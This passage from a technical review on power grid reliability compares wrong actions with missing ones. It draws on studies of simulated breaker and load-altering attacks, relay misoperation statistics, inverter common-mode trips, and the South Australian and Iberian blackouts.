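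Generator settings had a much larger effect. On a second test grid with 73 buses, Rezaei and colleagues compared two ways of dispatching the plants. The cheapest dispatch that met the N-1 rule relied on distant plants and loaded the important lines heavily. Its risk of very large blackouts peaked at about 70 percent of the reference demand and fell at higher demand, because nearby plants then produced more. When every plant produced a fixed share of the total, the risk of large blackouts was practically zero. A controller that sets plant output can therefore make the same pair of outages harmless or dangerous without disconnecting anything. Both dispatches satisfy N-1 security, so a check of single outages wouldn't reveal the difference.

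### Order and settings in simulated breaker attacks

Unlike a set of removals, commands have an order, which can change the outcome. Semertzis tested the effect of order in *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, using a model of the 39-bus grid that includes generator swings and protection relays. He opened the same five line breakers at one substation two seconds apart, in all 120 possible orders. Of these, 117 had a fairly small effect and three caused a major outage. At another substation, some orders led to a blackout because nearby relays tripped more lines between commands. Other orders didn't set off those relays, and the grid settled within seconds.

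An average over random orders would make the first substation look fairly safe. But a coordinated attacker would look for one of the three bad orders, which requires a good model of the grid and its relay settings. At several other substations, the order made no difference.

Semertzis also simulated something close to silence on the same grid. A flood of messages delayed the control centre's traffic by five to six seconds, but this barely affected the power system because local protection and control kept working. But wrong commands to open all the line breakers at one substation led to a near-total blackout in the worst cases. The comparison makes silence look less harmful than it could be, because the delayed messages still arrived and nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

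In *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids* (2023), Subramaniam Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues simulated a wrong setting combined with a wrong breaker command on a modified version of this grid. A false set point raised the voltage at one generator by 10 percent, and five seconds later a false command opened a line. Two plants lost their connection to the rest of the grid and shut down. The lines carrying replacement power became overloaded, and relays disconnected them. About 15 seconds after the first command, the grid had lost 5.2 gigawatts of demand and was blacked out. A removal model could include the open line but not the voltage change. The simulation doesn't test the two commands separately, so it can't show how much the false set point added.

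Wrong commands can also do harm when a correction is blocked, as it was by the frozen pressure reading in the simulated chemical reactor. Deleting the pressure sensor would model that failure reasonably well, but it became dangerous because of a false production reading, which can only come from a sensor that keeps reporting.

### Load-altering attacks and the role of timing

In a load-altering attack, someone simultaneously changes the demand of many high-power devices, such as electric car chargers or heat pumps. The attack doesn't need to disconnect any lines or plants, so it is a good test of what removal models leave out. A static attack changes demand once, while a dynamic attack changes it repeatedly in response to the grid's frequency.

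Dynamic attacks work against the governors by raising demand when the frequency drops. Let $\beta$ be the governors' response in megawatts per hertz, as before, and $C$ the response of the altered devices. After a loss of $\Delta P$ megawatts, the frequency settles lower by

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta P}{\beta - C}.$$

In the earlier example, where $\beta$ was 20,000 and a 200-megawatt plant failed, a $C$ of 15,000 would quadruple the frequency drop to 0.04 hertz. As $C$ approaches 20,000, the governors can no longer restore the balance, and the frequency keeps falling until relays disconnect something or the attacker runs out of devices. This formula ignores delays and generator swings, which can make the grid unstable at a smaller $C$.

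*Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* (Goodridge, Zocca and Lakshminarayana, 2023) simulated such attacks on the 39-bus grid. Because N-1 security makes harmful cases rare, the study used an algorithm that skips harmless combinations of attack size, location and timing. It found about 16,500 attacks that caused at least one disconnection. Because the algorithm searches for successful attacks, that number doesn't indicate how likely an attack is to succeed.

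Two kinds of attack caused especially large cascades.

| | Repeated changes | Single large change |
|---|---|---|
| Time between changes | Under 10 seconds | Over 50 seconds |
| Average change in demand | Under 4 gigawatts | Over 7 gigawatts |
| Average cascade | 9 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts |

The cascade figures add disconnected generation to disconnected demand, so they can exceed the grid's total demand. Demand in the standard version of this grid is roughly 6 gigawatts, so an average change of more than 7 gigawatts seems unrealistic as a threat, and even 4 gigawatts would be enormous.

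With 50 seconds between changes, an attacker had to move at least 1,550 megawatts of demand to disconnect anything. With 10 seconds between changes, 300 megawatts could be enough, about a fifth as much. Goodridge and colleagues compare this to about 45,000 charging electric cars. The attacker also needs up-to-date information about the frequency, and the model assumes that the devices respond immediately.

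### Do existing protections contain these attacks?

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) argued that an attacker with control of many high-wattage appliances could disrupt a power grid and start cascading failures. *Not everything is dark and gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) replied that existing protections contain most such events. According to Goodridge and colleagues, the 2018 simulations greatly overestimated the cascades because they left out N-1 security and load shedding, the automatic disconnection of some customers when frequency falls. The 2019 study included both. Each study tested only a few specific attacks.

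The rare-event results mostly support the reply when the attacker controls a small share of demand. Nothing disconnected when at most 10 percent of the load was vulnerable. Between 10 and 20 percent, the only response was load shedding, and generators tripped only at 20 percent or more.

Whether the middle range counts as contained depends on what the protections are meant to do. Load shedding can prevent a total blackout, but it does so by cutting off customers, which may be all the attacker wants. The case for containment is also weaker when the attacker can change demand again a few seconds after load shedding corrects the first imbalance. Cascades were largest at the evening peak, when most of the generating capacity was already in use.

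More recent work has not settled the disagreement. The 2025 co-simulation of load-altering attacks mentioned earlier supports the reply, since the grid stayed stable. But in the 2026 study of electric car charging, also mentioned earlier, attacks could exceed the N-1 margin, which supports the alarm. Once an attack exceeds that margin, the first defence has failed, and the size of the blackout depends on load shedding and how the relays respond.

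## What do protection relays show about wrong action and missing action?

Engineers have long designed protection relays to avoid both wrong and missing actions, and they record both kinds of error in service. In North America, about 95 percent of the recorded errors are unnecessary trips. But a relay that stays idle during a fault can do far more harm than one that disconnects a healthy line, so the count alone doesn't show which kind of error does more damage in total.

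### Security and dependability

An unnecessary trip occurs when a protection device disconnects equipment that should have stayed connected, and a failure to trip occurs when it leaves equipment connected that it should have disconnected. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) explains the engineers' terms for avoiding each. Security means never tripping when there is no fault on the protected equipment, and dependability means always clearing a fault when there is one. Security in this sense is unrelated to attackers or to N-1 security.

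A relay setting that reduces missed trips usually increases unwanted ones. If a relay trips at a lower current, it catches more faults but is also more likely to trip on a heavy load. Bae and Thorp (1997), in *An Importance Sampling Application*, argue that protection favours dependability (tripping whenever there is a fault) even at the expense of the wider grid, and that the vast majority of relay errors are therefore unwanted trips. This preference makes sense for a single line, because a fault that stays connected can destroy equipment, while a grid with N-1 security can withstand the loss of one healthy line.

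The same preference can cause a relay to issue a wrong command when a signal is missing. On some lines, the relays at the two ends exchange signals because neither can reliably distinguish a fault near the far end from one just beyond it. In one common scheme that Barnes and colleagues describe, the far relay sends a blocking signal if the fault is beyond the line. If the channel has failed, the signal doesn't arrive, and the near relay disconnects a healthy line while other relays disconnect the faulty one. Another scheme sends the blocking signal continuously, so a failed channel can be detected before a fault occurs.

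### What a second and third relay change

Suppose a relay trips in 1 percent of the cases where it shouldn't and fails to trip in 1 percent of the cases where it should. Engineers can combine several such relays in different ways.

| Arrangement | Unnecessary trip | Failure to trip |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two relays, either may trip | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two relays, both must agree | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
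| Three relays, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

If either of two relays may trip the line, both have to fail for a fault to stay connected, which has a probability of $0.01^2$. But one wrong relay is enough for an unnecessary trip, and the probability of that is $1-0.99^2$. If both must agree, the two figures swap. With three relays and a majority vote, at least two have to be wrong in the same direction:

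$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

Voting therefore makes both errors about 34 times rarer, as long as the relays err independently. If a tenth of the errors instead come from a setting that all three relays share, the probability of a wrong vote is about 0.0012, and voting makes errors only 8 times rarer. Barnes and colleagues cite an analysis of transformer protection in which two-of-three voting made misoperations only three times rarer.

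Barnes and colleagues recommend using identical relays rather than trying to solve this with relays from different manufacturers. Different brands often contain components from the same suppliers, and engineers who have to configure several brands are more likely to get a setting wrong. Independence is also a problem when AI controllers vote or when thousands of solar inverters share settings.

### Hidden failures

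A hidden failure is a relay defect that has no effect until a nearby disturbance exposes it. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a Virginia Tech report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calls the area where a disturbance will activate the defect its region of vulnerability. A backup relay, for example, waits before it reacts to a fault on a neighbouring line, so that the relay on that line can act first. If the backup relay's timer is stuck, it trips immediately when that line has a fault, but nobody notices the defect before then. Digital relays test themselves, but they can't check whether their settings are right.

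In the July 2, 1996 blackout in the western United States, a relay acted when it should not have. According to Bae and Thorp, a flashover near one 345-kilovolt line exposed a relay error that disconnected another line from the same power station. An automatic scheme then tripped two of the station's generators.

*Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (Chen, Thorp and Dobson, 2005) presents a cascade model built around such defects.

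1. Trip a randomly chosen line and calculate the new flows.
2. If a line now exceeds its limit, trip it and recalculate.
3. If no line does, find the exposed lines, which are all those connected to either end of the last line that tripped. Each may trip wrongly, with a probability that depends on its load. If more than one would trip, only the one with the highest probability does.
4. If the grid has split, follow each part separately.
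5. After every third trip, and whenever the grid splits, adjust the generators and disconnect as little demand as possible to bring every line within its limit.
6. Stop when no more lines trip, and record the demand lost.

An exposed line trips wrongly with probability $p$ as long as its flow is within its limit. Above the limit, if $f$ is the flow divided by the limit, the probability rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at $f = 1.4$:

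$$h(f) = p + (1-p)\,\frac{f-1}{0.4}, \qquad 1 \le f \le 1.4.$$

The base value of $p$ is 0.01. At 20 percent above the limit, the probability is about one half. Since step 2 trips overloaded lines anyway, the constant $p$ probably matters more than the slope. A line that doesn't trip wrongly on its first exposure can't do so later in the same cascade.

Even a small $p$ undermines N-1 security. If a faulty line has six neighbours and $p = 0.01$ for each, the chance that at least one of them trips wrongly is $1-0.99^6$, or about 6 percent. One fault in 17 would then become a double outage.

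Step 5, the redispatch, chooses the output $P_i$ of each generator and the demand $C_k$ to disconnect at each place:

$$\min \sum_k C_k \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i P_i + \sum_k C_k = \sum_k D_k,$$

where $D_k$ is the original demand, and generators and lines must stay within their limits.

Chen and colleagues ran the model on a 179-bus version of the western US grid and on the 118-bus test grid. Large blackouts became rarer as $p$ fell, but even cutting it from 0.02 to 0.005 in every relay left them far more common than an exponential distribution would predict. More reserve generation had a clearer effect, and the excess of large blackouts disappeared once reserves passed about 20 percent. Redispatching after every trip instead of every fourth reduced the expected loss by almost 60 percent, so late corrective action can matter a great deal in a cascade that also involves wrong trips. The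 study doesn't give a comparable percentage for $p$ or include failures to trip, so its results can't be used to rank the two relay errors.

The value of $p$ is uncertain. A value of about 0.01 reproduces the spread of blackout sizes in North American data. As a check, Chen and colleagues reasoned that a major disturbance takes four or five hidden failures, so its probability is about $p^5$. The western grid had about 150 major disturbances in 16 years. If a cascade could start in any of the 60 cycles in each second, that is about 5 per billion opportunities, which gives a $p$ of about 0.02. But one opportunity per hour would give a $p$ of about 0.25, so the check provides little support for the 0.01 value.

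More hidden failures can make a cascade smaller. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Meyur, 2022) found this in one simulated case, using a model that includes voltage and generator swings. This is possible because an unnecessary trip sometimes relieves other equipment, as in the earlier example where opening one line removed an overload.

### What the North American records show

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards and collects reports of every misoperation, its term for unnecessary trips, failures to trip and trips that come too late. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 protection operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3 percent for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025.

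*Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021) breaks down the NERC misoperation data for 2016 to 2020 by type. Unnecessary trips made up 95.5 percent, failures to trip 3.1 percent and slow trips 1.4 percent. If those shares still held in 2024, there were about 1,036 unnecessary trips, 34 failures to trip and 15 slow trips.

Wrong settings were the largest single cause, at 23 percent of the total. Failed communication caused about 11 percent, and 98 percent of those cases were unnecessary trips, as one would expect from schemes that trip when a blocking signal doesn't arrive.

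Misoperations are much more common in serious events than in routine ones. They occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission events (57 percent) that met NERC's reporting criteria in 2024. Chen and colleagues cite older NERC studies that found relays contributed to more than 70 percent of major disturbances. That figure includes both wrong trips and failures to trip. A relay that tripped on ordinary load current started the 1965 Northeast blackout, while several relays failed to trip in the 1977 New York City blackout.

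These percentages are also weak evidence about cause, because relays have more chances to misoperate in a large event. If each operation has a 5.6 percent chance of going wrong, an event with 15 operations has a 58 percent chance of including at least one misoperation, even if misoperations never make an event worse.

By contrast, according to NERC, none of the 42 reported events in 2024 in which a control centre lost some or all functions of its energy management system led to a loss of generation, lines or customer demand. Of these events, 27 involved a complete loss of monitoring or control. Such outages lasted 77 minutes on average between 2020 and 2024, so few of them probably coincided with a serious disturbance.

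### Do misoperations cause 70 percent of double outages?

Barnes and colleagues state that relay misoperations cause 70 percent of double outages. If true, this would be strong evidence that wrong trips are the main way grids lose the protection of N-1 security. They take the figure from a 2013 conference paper on designing protection systems but don't say which grid or period it covers. They also cite an estimate that 10 percent of protection operations are misoperations, well above the rates NERC has recorded since 2020.

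Outage records neither confirm nor rule out the figure. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2025) groups connected lines that failed within the same minute. In 19 years of data from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in Washington and Oregon, 93 percent of the 11,836 groups contained one line, 5 percent two and 2 percent three or more. Records from New York were similar.

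That is about 44 multiple outages a year on the Bonneville grid. If its outages were independent and spread evenly over the year, two would start in the same minute less than once a year. The outages are clearly related, but misoperation is only one possible cause. For groups of three or more lines, dispatchers most often blamed lightning and trouble on other companies' equipment, at 15 percent each. Automatic schemes that disconnect lines on purpose accounted for another 12 percent. Dobson and colleagues give no such breakdown for pairs, so the 70 percent figure is too uncertain to use in a severity ratio.

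### Why the count doesn't settle the damage

The share of unnecessary trips is high partly because relays have more opportunities to trip wrongly than to fail to trip. When a line has a fault, its own protection must trip and the protection on every neighbouring line must not. With ten neighbouring lines and a 1 percent chance of either error, there will be on average ten unnecessary trips for every failure to trip. A relay can also trip wrongly when there is no fault, whereas a dead relay is recorded only if a fault occurs before someone repairs it. The count of failures to trip therefore already includes the factor $q$ from the severity ratio, the chance that a disturbance hits during the silence.

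NERC's counting rule widens the gap. An unnecessary trip by any relay counts as a misoperation, but a relay's failure to trip doesn't if another relay on the same equipment clears the fault correctly. For the pair in which either relay may trip, equal rates of the two errors in each relay would produce 199 unnecessary trips for every recorded failure, given equal numbers of opportunities.

A failure to trip can also disconnect more equipment than an unnecessary trip. Suppose five lines meet at a substation and one has a fault. If a neighbouring line trips unnecessarily, the grid loses two lines. If the faulty line's own protection fails, backup relays at the far ends of the other four lines may have to clear the fault, in which case the grid loses all five. The fault also lasts longer, and ReliabilityFirst's *Protection System Misoperations* names equipment damage as the main risk of a failure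 to operate.

NERC's *Misoperations Impact Score* is meant to account for severity. It weights the type of error at 40 percent, voltage at 30 percent, equipment at 20 percent and cause at 10 percent. The table applies only the type factor to Sticht's shares.

| Type of error | Share of count | Severity factor | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary trip during a fault elsewhere | 52.4% | 0.667 | 65% |
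| Unnecessary trip without a fault | 43.2% | 0.333 | 27% |
| Failure to trip during a fault | 2.4% | 1 | 5% |
| Slow trip during a fault | 1.2% | 1 | 2% |
| Other | 0.8% | 0.167 or 0.667 | 1% |

Unnecessary trips still make up 92 percent after weighting, but the weighting factors are engineering judgements and cover a narrow range. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes a 345-kilovolt generator whose protection failed to trip during a fault because of an error by maintenance or construction staff. This failure scored 0.94 out of 1, while an unnecessary trip of the same generator without a fault, from the same cause, would score 0.67. Few engineers would agree that leaving a generator connected to a fault is only 40 percent worse than switching it off by mistake, as these scores imply.

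Unnecessary trips are about 30 times as common as failures to trip, so the two would do equal total damage if each failure to trip did about 30 times as much on average. That is plausible, because 43 percent of misoperations are unnecessary trips without a fault, and under N-1 security many of these probably don't interrupt power to customers. The published statistics don't give the demand lost for each type of error, so the true ratio of average damage could be above or below 30.

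## What happens when thousands of devices make the same mistake at once?

A relay that trips a healthy line usually removes one piece of equipment from the grid. Inverters, which connect solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines, can cause much larger losses because thousands of them may run the same software with the same settings. In a common-mode failure, many devices fail together because they share a design, a setting or an input. Such failures have cut solar output in California and Texas by more than 1,000 megawatts within moments, and one blacked out South Australia in 2016. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, some plants disconnected too early while others did too little to control the voltage.

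### How an inverter decides what to do

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into alternating current by switching transistors thousands of times a second. In a conventional generator, magnetic forces keep the rotor in step with the grid. An inverter has no rotor, so its software has to measure the grid's voltage wave, calculate its frequency and timing, and shape the current to match.

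Inverters can also help control voltage through reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars.

When a short circuit makes the voltage dip, the software can keep injecting current, pause, or disconnect. The Australian market operator's report *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (AEMO, 2017) describes one type of wind turbine that stays connected if the voltage drops to 5 percent of normal for up to 300 milliseconds, and disconnects if the dip is deeper or longer. Staying connected through a disturbance is called riding through it.

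| What the inverter does | Why | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses its output, then resumes | The voltage has left a set range | Resembles silence |
| Disconnects although the frequency is normal | The software misread the frequency | Active misoperation |
| Disconnects during a dip it could withstand | A setting is too strict | Active misoperation |
| Supplies reactive power when the voltage is too high | A wrong setting or a sensor wired backwards | Active misoperation |
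| Doesn't react to a rising voltage | Voltage control is switched off | Resembles silence |

A paused inverter does more harm than a silent controller whose plant holds its last setting, because the paused inverter supplies no power until it resumes. If hundreds of plants pause together, the grid has to replace all of their output at once.

### What a shared flaw does to the odds

Suppose a grid has 100 solar plants of 20 megawatts each, and each has a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly during a disturbance. The expected loss is $100 \times 0.01 \times 20 = 20$ megawatts, whether or not the plants share a flaw.

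If the plants fail independently, the chance of losing ten or more at once is

$$\sum_{n=10}^{100}\binom{100}{n}\,0.01^n\,0.99^{100-n} \approx 7.6\times10^{-8},$$

or about 1 in 13 million. If one shared flaw decides for all of them, there is a 1 percent chance of losing all 2,000 megawatts and a 99 percent chance of losing nothing. Operators who hold 1,000 megawatts in reserve for the loss of their largest power station would have only half of what they need.

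Even a small share of common-cause failures makes large simultaneous losses much more likely. Suppose a tenth of the wrong trips come from a common flaw and the rest are independent. The chance that all 100 plants trip together in any given disturbance is then 1 in 1,000, so a loss of ten or more plants is about 13,000 times as likely as it would be if all trips were independent. The difference would hardly show in records of individual plant failures, because each plant still fails in 1 percent of disturbances.

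### False frequency readings in California, and repeats in Texas

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused short circuits on high-voltage lines in Southern California. Relays cleared them normally, but after one fault the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) covers the event. *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, describes two causes. Some inverters stopped because they misread the frequency almost instantly, and others because they were set to stop whenever the voltage left a range of 0.9 to 1.1 times normal.

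NERC attributed about 700 megawatts of the loss to false frequency readings and about 450 to the voltage setting that made inverters pause. A short circuit distorts the voltage wave, and the software misread the distortion as a frequency below 57 hertz, though the real frequency stayed above 59.8. The inverters tripped within about 10 milliseconds, before the relays had cleared the fault. A longer delay before tripping would have prevented most of these trips, since the distortion ended with the fault. In this event, the mistaken trips removed more power than the pauses did, but the pauses alone were as large as the loss of a medium-sized power station.

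NERC then issued an alert about inverter settings, but similar losses continued. NERC (2021) reported that Texas lost over 1,100 megawatts of solar power on May 9, 2021, at plants up to 200 miles from a fault near Odessa. The fault was on a transformer at a gas-fired power plant, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022). On June 4, 2022, another fault near Odessa led to the loss of 1,711 megawatts of solar power and 844 megawatts of conventional generation. The total of 2,555 megawatts was close to the 2,750 megawatts that NERC treats as the largest loss the Texas grid should be able to withstand.

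The Odessa losses had several causes. NERC found that some inverters had lost track of the grid's timing, some had tripped on high voltage or high current, and others had paused. The plants failed together because the same voltage dip reached all of them. Buying inverters from different manufacturers therefore offers limited protection, since a shared disturbance can expose different flaws at the same time.

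The western grid had similar losses in 2024. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists 1,046 megawatts lost from 28 units on March 25, 532 from 8 units on May 12, and 698 from 22 units on May 20. In each case the relays had cleared the original fault correctly.

### South Australia and Virginia: software that counts voltage dips

On September 28, 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia, and a series of faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. The wind turbines withstood each dip. But many had a protection feature that counted the dips and stopped the turbine when the number passed a limit, to prevent mechanical stress and overheating.

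| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Output before, MW | Output at the end, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five farms, including Hallett and North Brown Hill | 2 | 226 | 28 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North and Snowtown South | 5 | 191 | −3 |
| Mt Millar | No limit, but pauses during each deep dip | 67 | 2 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 97 | 71 |

The farms in the first three rows lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. High wind speeds caused only about 35 megawatts of that loss. Waterloo went through six dips but stayed connected, and its output was still recovering when the state lost its main link to neighbouring Victoria. Output can be slightly negative because a stopped wind farm still uses some power.

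That link had picked up the missing power. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, the link's own protection tripped it, and South Australia lost another 900 megawatts. The frequency fell too fast for automatic load shedding, which needed 150 to 250 milliseconds to act, and 850,000 customers lost power.

AEMO simulated the same storm without the dip limits but with a 200-megawatt loss from high wind, and the state stayed connected to Victoria. The farms with a limit of two lost almost exactly 200 megawatts, so their trips alone probably wouldn't have caused the blackout. It took the additional losses from the farms with a limit of five and from Mt Millar. Mt Millar's output resembled silence, because its turbines stop injecting current when the voltage falls below 80 percent of normal and then return slowly, at 8 megawatts a second, so the farm needed about eight seconds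 to recover.

Before the blackout, AEMO didn't know that the counting feature existed, because the manufacturers' simulation models didn't include it. Simulated N-1 testing with those models could not have revealed the problem. AEMO also traced the unexpected behaviour of voltage-control equipment at one wind farm to current sensors connected the wrong way round.

The owners soon raised the limits, from 2 to at least 6 at the first group of farms and from 5 to 20 at the second. On March 3, 2017, South Australia had three severe faults within two seconds, and every running farm in the first group stayed connected. AEMO thinks the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of those farms' turbines.

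The same logic can disconnect consumers. On July 10, 2024, a faulty 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds as its breakers repeatedly tried to reconnect it. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. According to NERC's review, some of their backup systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, kept the data centres off the grid until someone reconnected them by hand. The grid suddenly had too much power, so voltage and frequency rose. Each data centre had protected its own computers, but together they caused a disturbance as large as the loss of a big power station.

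### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was the worst European blackout in over 20 years and the first in which excessive voltage drove the cascade. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the full report, presents the panel's findings.

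In the half hour before the blackout, operators twice damped oscillations, which are slow swings of power between parts of the European grid, by reducing exports and connecting more lines. This also raised the voltage, because it spread less power over more lines, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies more reactive power than it absorbs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the last minute and a half in more detail.

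| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller ones lose another 208 MW, and net demand on local grids rises by 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW trips in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
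| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France have opened, as have those to Morocco |

The three groups of trips removed 2,010 megawatts in 21 seconds, about as much as the 100 plants in the earlier example. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the trips also raised the voltage. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and when it stopped, the voltage rose further and brought other plants to their trip settings. The Granada plants alone had been absorbing 165 megavars.

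### Plants that tripped too early

When the Granada plants tripped, the transmission grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. The relay measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it was too high. The reading may have been correct even though the trip harmed the wider grid. Local voltage control or a better setting could have kept the plants connected.

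Other plants tripped unnecessarily. Their overvoltage settings were below the level the rules required, and some tripped instantly, so even a brief spike could disconnect them. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips violated the applicable requirements.

Some trips may have complied with the rules and still made the cascade worse. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A plant could therefore legally disconnect at a voltage barely above the grid's permitted maximum. Since the voltage passed 435 kilovolts during the cascade, correct settings would have delayed some trips but not necessarily prevented them.

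The number of wrong trips remains uncertain. Several plant owners had no fault records, and the panel couldn't determine the cause of some disconnections, pv magazine reported. For rooftop solar, the panel relied on data from two inverter manufacturers, which showed that systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose. Grid operators couldn't see or control most of these systems.

Shared connections made the losses larger. In Spain, dozens of plants with different owners may feed into the grid through one private substation. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, explains that the grid operator had no live voltage measurements from these networks and assessed the plants as if they would fail independently. In the Granada trip, one relay disconnected wind, solar panel and solar thermal plants together because they shared a transformer, so the mix of technologies offered no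 protection.

### Plants that did not control the voltage

Most large renewable plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to output. A plant in this mode doesn't respond to voltage. At a typical power factor of 0.98, the change in reactive power is

$$\Delta Q \approx 0.203\,\Delta P,$$

so when plants that were absorbing reactive power cut their output by 500 megawatts, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less. The voltage was already rising, and this pushed it higher. A plant that controls voltage would have absorbed more, even while its output fell.

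The plants were following Spanish regulations, so the fault was in the rules, not the inverters. Morão writes that 24 gigawatts of renewable capacity in Spain could have controlled voltage, but the grid operator sent instructions by email and allowed a few days to carry them out. In Portugal, the operator sent settings directly to plants above 1 megawatt. No Portuguese plant tripped before 12:33:18, which Morão takes as evidence that the Portuguese approach works. This evidence is fairly weak because the voltage rise was centred in Spain and Portugal also had a lower voltage limit of 420 kilovolts.

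Spain paid conventional power stations to control voltage, but several reached their required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time. The operator had ordered one southern plant to absorb more reactive power on similar days but sent no order on April 28, and the missing command left the plant at a lower default that didn't suit the situation. Another plant moved towards the right value too slowly. According to Balkan Green Energy News, a Spanish government committee found that some units actively misoperated, producing reactive power when they should have absorbed it.

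Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was connected, but only about a third was connected in the south.

Figures that Morão takes from the panel's report show how much help was missing in southern Spain at the start of the cascade.

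| Source of change | Megavars |
|---|---|
| Absorption lost through output cuts at fixed power factor (all of Spain) | about 100 |
| Absorption lost in the Granada trip | 165 |
| Unused capacity at conventional power stations in the south | 1,002 |
| Disconnected reactors in the south | 2,700 |

The unused capacity was about 14 times the first two losses combined. If the later trips removed as much absorption per megawatt as the Granada trip, the losses would total about 1,030 megavars, less than a third of the unused capacity. That estimate is probably high, since plants at a power factor of 0.98 absorb only about 0.2 megavars per megawatt.

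These totals overstate how much could have helped in time. Reactive power is most useful close to where the voltage is too high, and manual switching was too slow for the final seconds. The grid had reached the limit of what its controls could deliver quickly. Morão concludes that it had already reached its ceiling for absorption, but plenty of equipment was standing by.

### Which failure mattered more in Spain?

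The panel found no single cause. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report, which identifies ineffective voltage control as the key phenomenon. The report also concludes that even much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the peninsula's grid synchronized with Europe's.

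This makes the failure to act at least as important as the wrong trips. As with the severity ratio, the harm from inaction depended on timing. Plants had run at fixed power factor for years without causing a blackout. On April 28 the voltage was already high, and the lack of control combined with early trips to cause a cascade within 21 seconds.

The emergency systems worked as designed, but they were designed for ordinary power shortages. When the frequency fell, load shedding also reduced the load on the lines. This tends to raise the voltage, so a command that would have been right in a shortage could add to the overvoltage. The panel recommended redesigning these defences to cover fast changes in voltage.

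### New rules, and the risk of making every plant alike

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, sent the regulator a proposal for better voltage control in July 2021, and the regulator decided in 2022 to test it first, according to MIT CEEPR (2025), an energy policy centre. The regulator adopted the revised procedure only after the blackout. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) also called for all generation to provide dynamic voltage control and for a review of overvoltage settings in the networks that plants share.

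The European panel's 2026 recommendations go further. They include automatic switching of reactors, a normal voltage limit of 420 kilovolts in Spain, checks of protection settings, and a requirement that small solar systems stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. The panel cannot enforce them. In the United States, FERC approved a NERC standard in July 2025 that requires inverter-based plants to ride through specified voltage and frequency disturbances.

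Such rules remove known flaws but can create a new shared threshold. Suppose 100 plants of 20 megawatts each stay connected up to 440 kilovolts and trip just above that. A voltage of 441 kilovolts would disconnect all 2,000 megawatts. If engineers spread the trip settings evenly between 440 and 450 kilovolts, the same voltage would disconnect 200 megawatts. Morão suggests that staggered settings might have prevented some of the simultaneous trips in Spain. Staggering would help only if the equipment can tolerate the higher voltages and if other plants absorb enough reactive power before the next group reaches its limit.

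## What happened when real automated systems issued harmful commands?

The inverter losses and the Iberian blackout involved both wrong actions and missing ones. In other incidents the two are easier to tell apart, and official and company reports often record how long people took to notice the failure and stop it. When systems issued wrong commands, people usually noticed a problem quickly but took much longer to stop it. But the largest blackout among these cases followed a silent failure that control room operators didn't notice for almost an hour and a half.

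### Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025

On December 23, 2015, attackers opened breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. These figures come from *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A US government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but couldn't independently examine the technical evidence.

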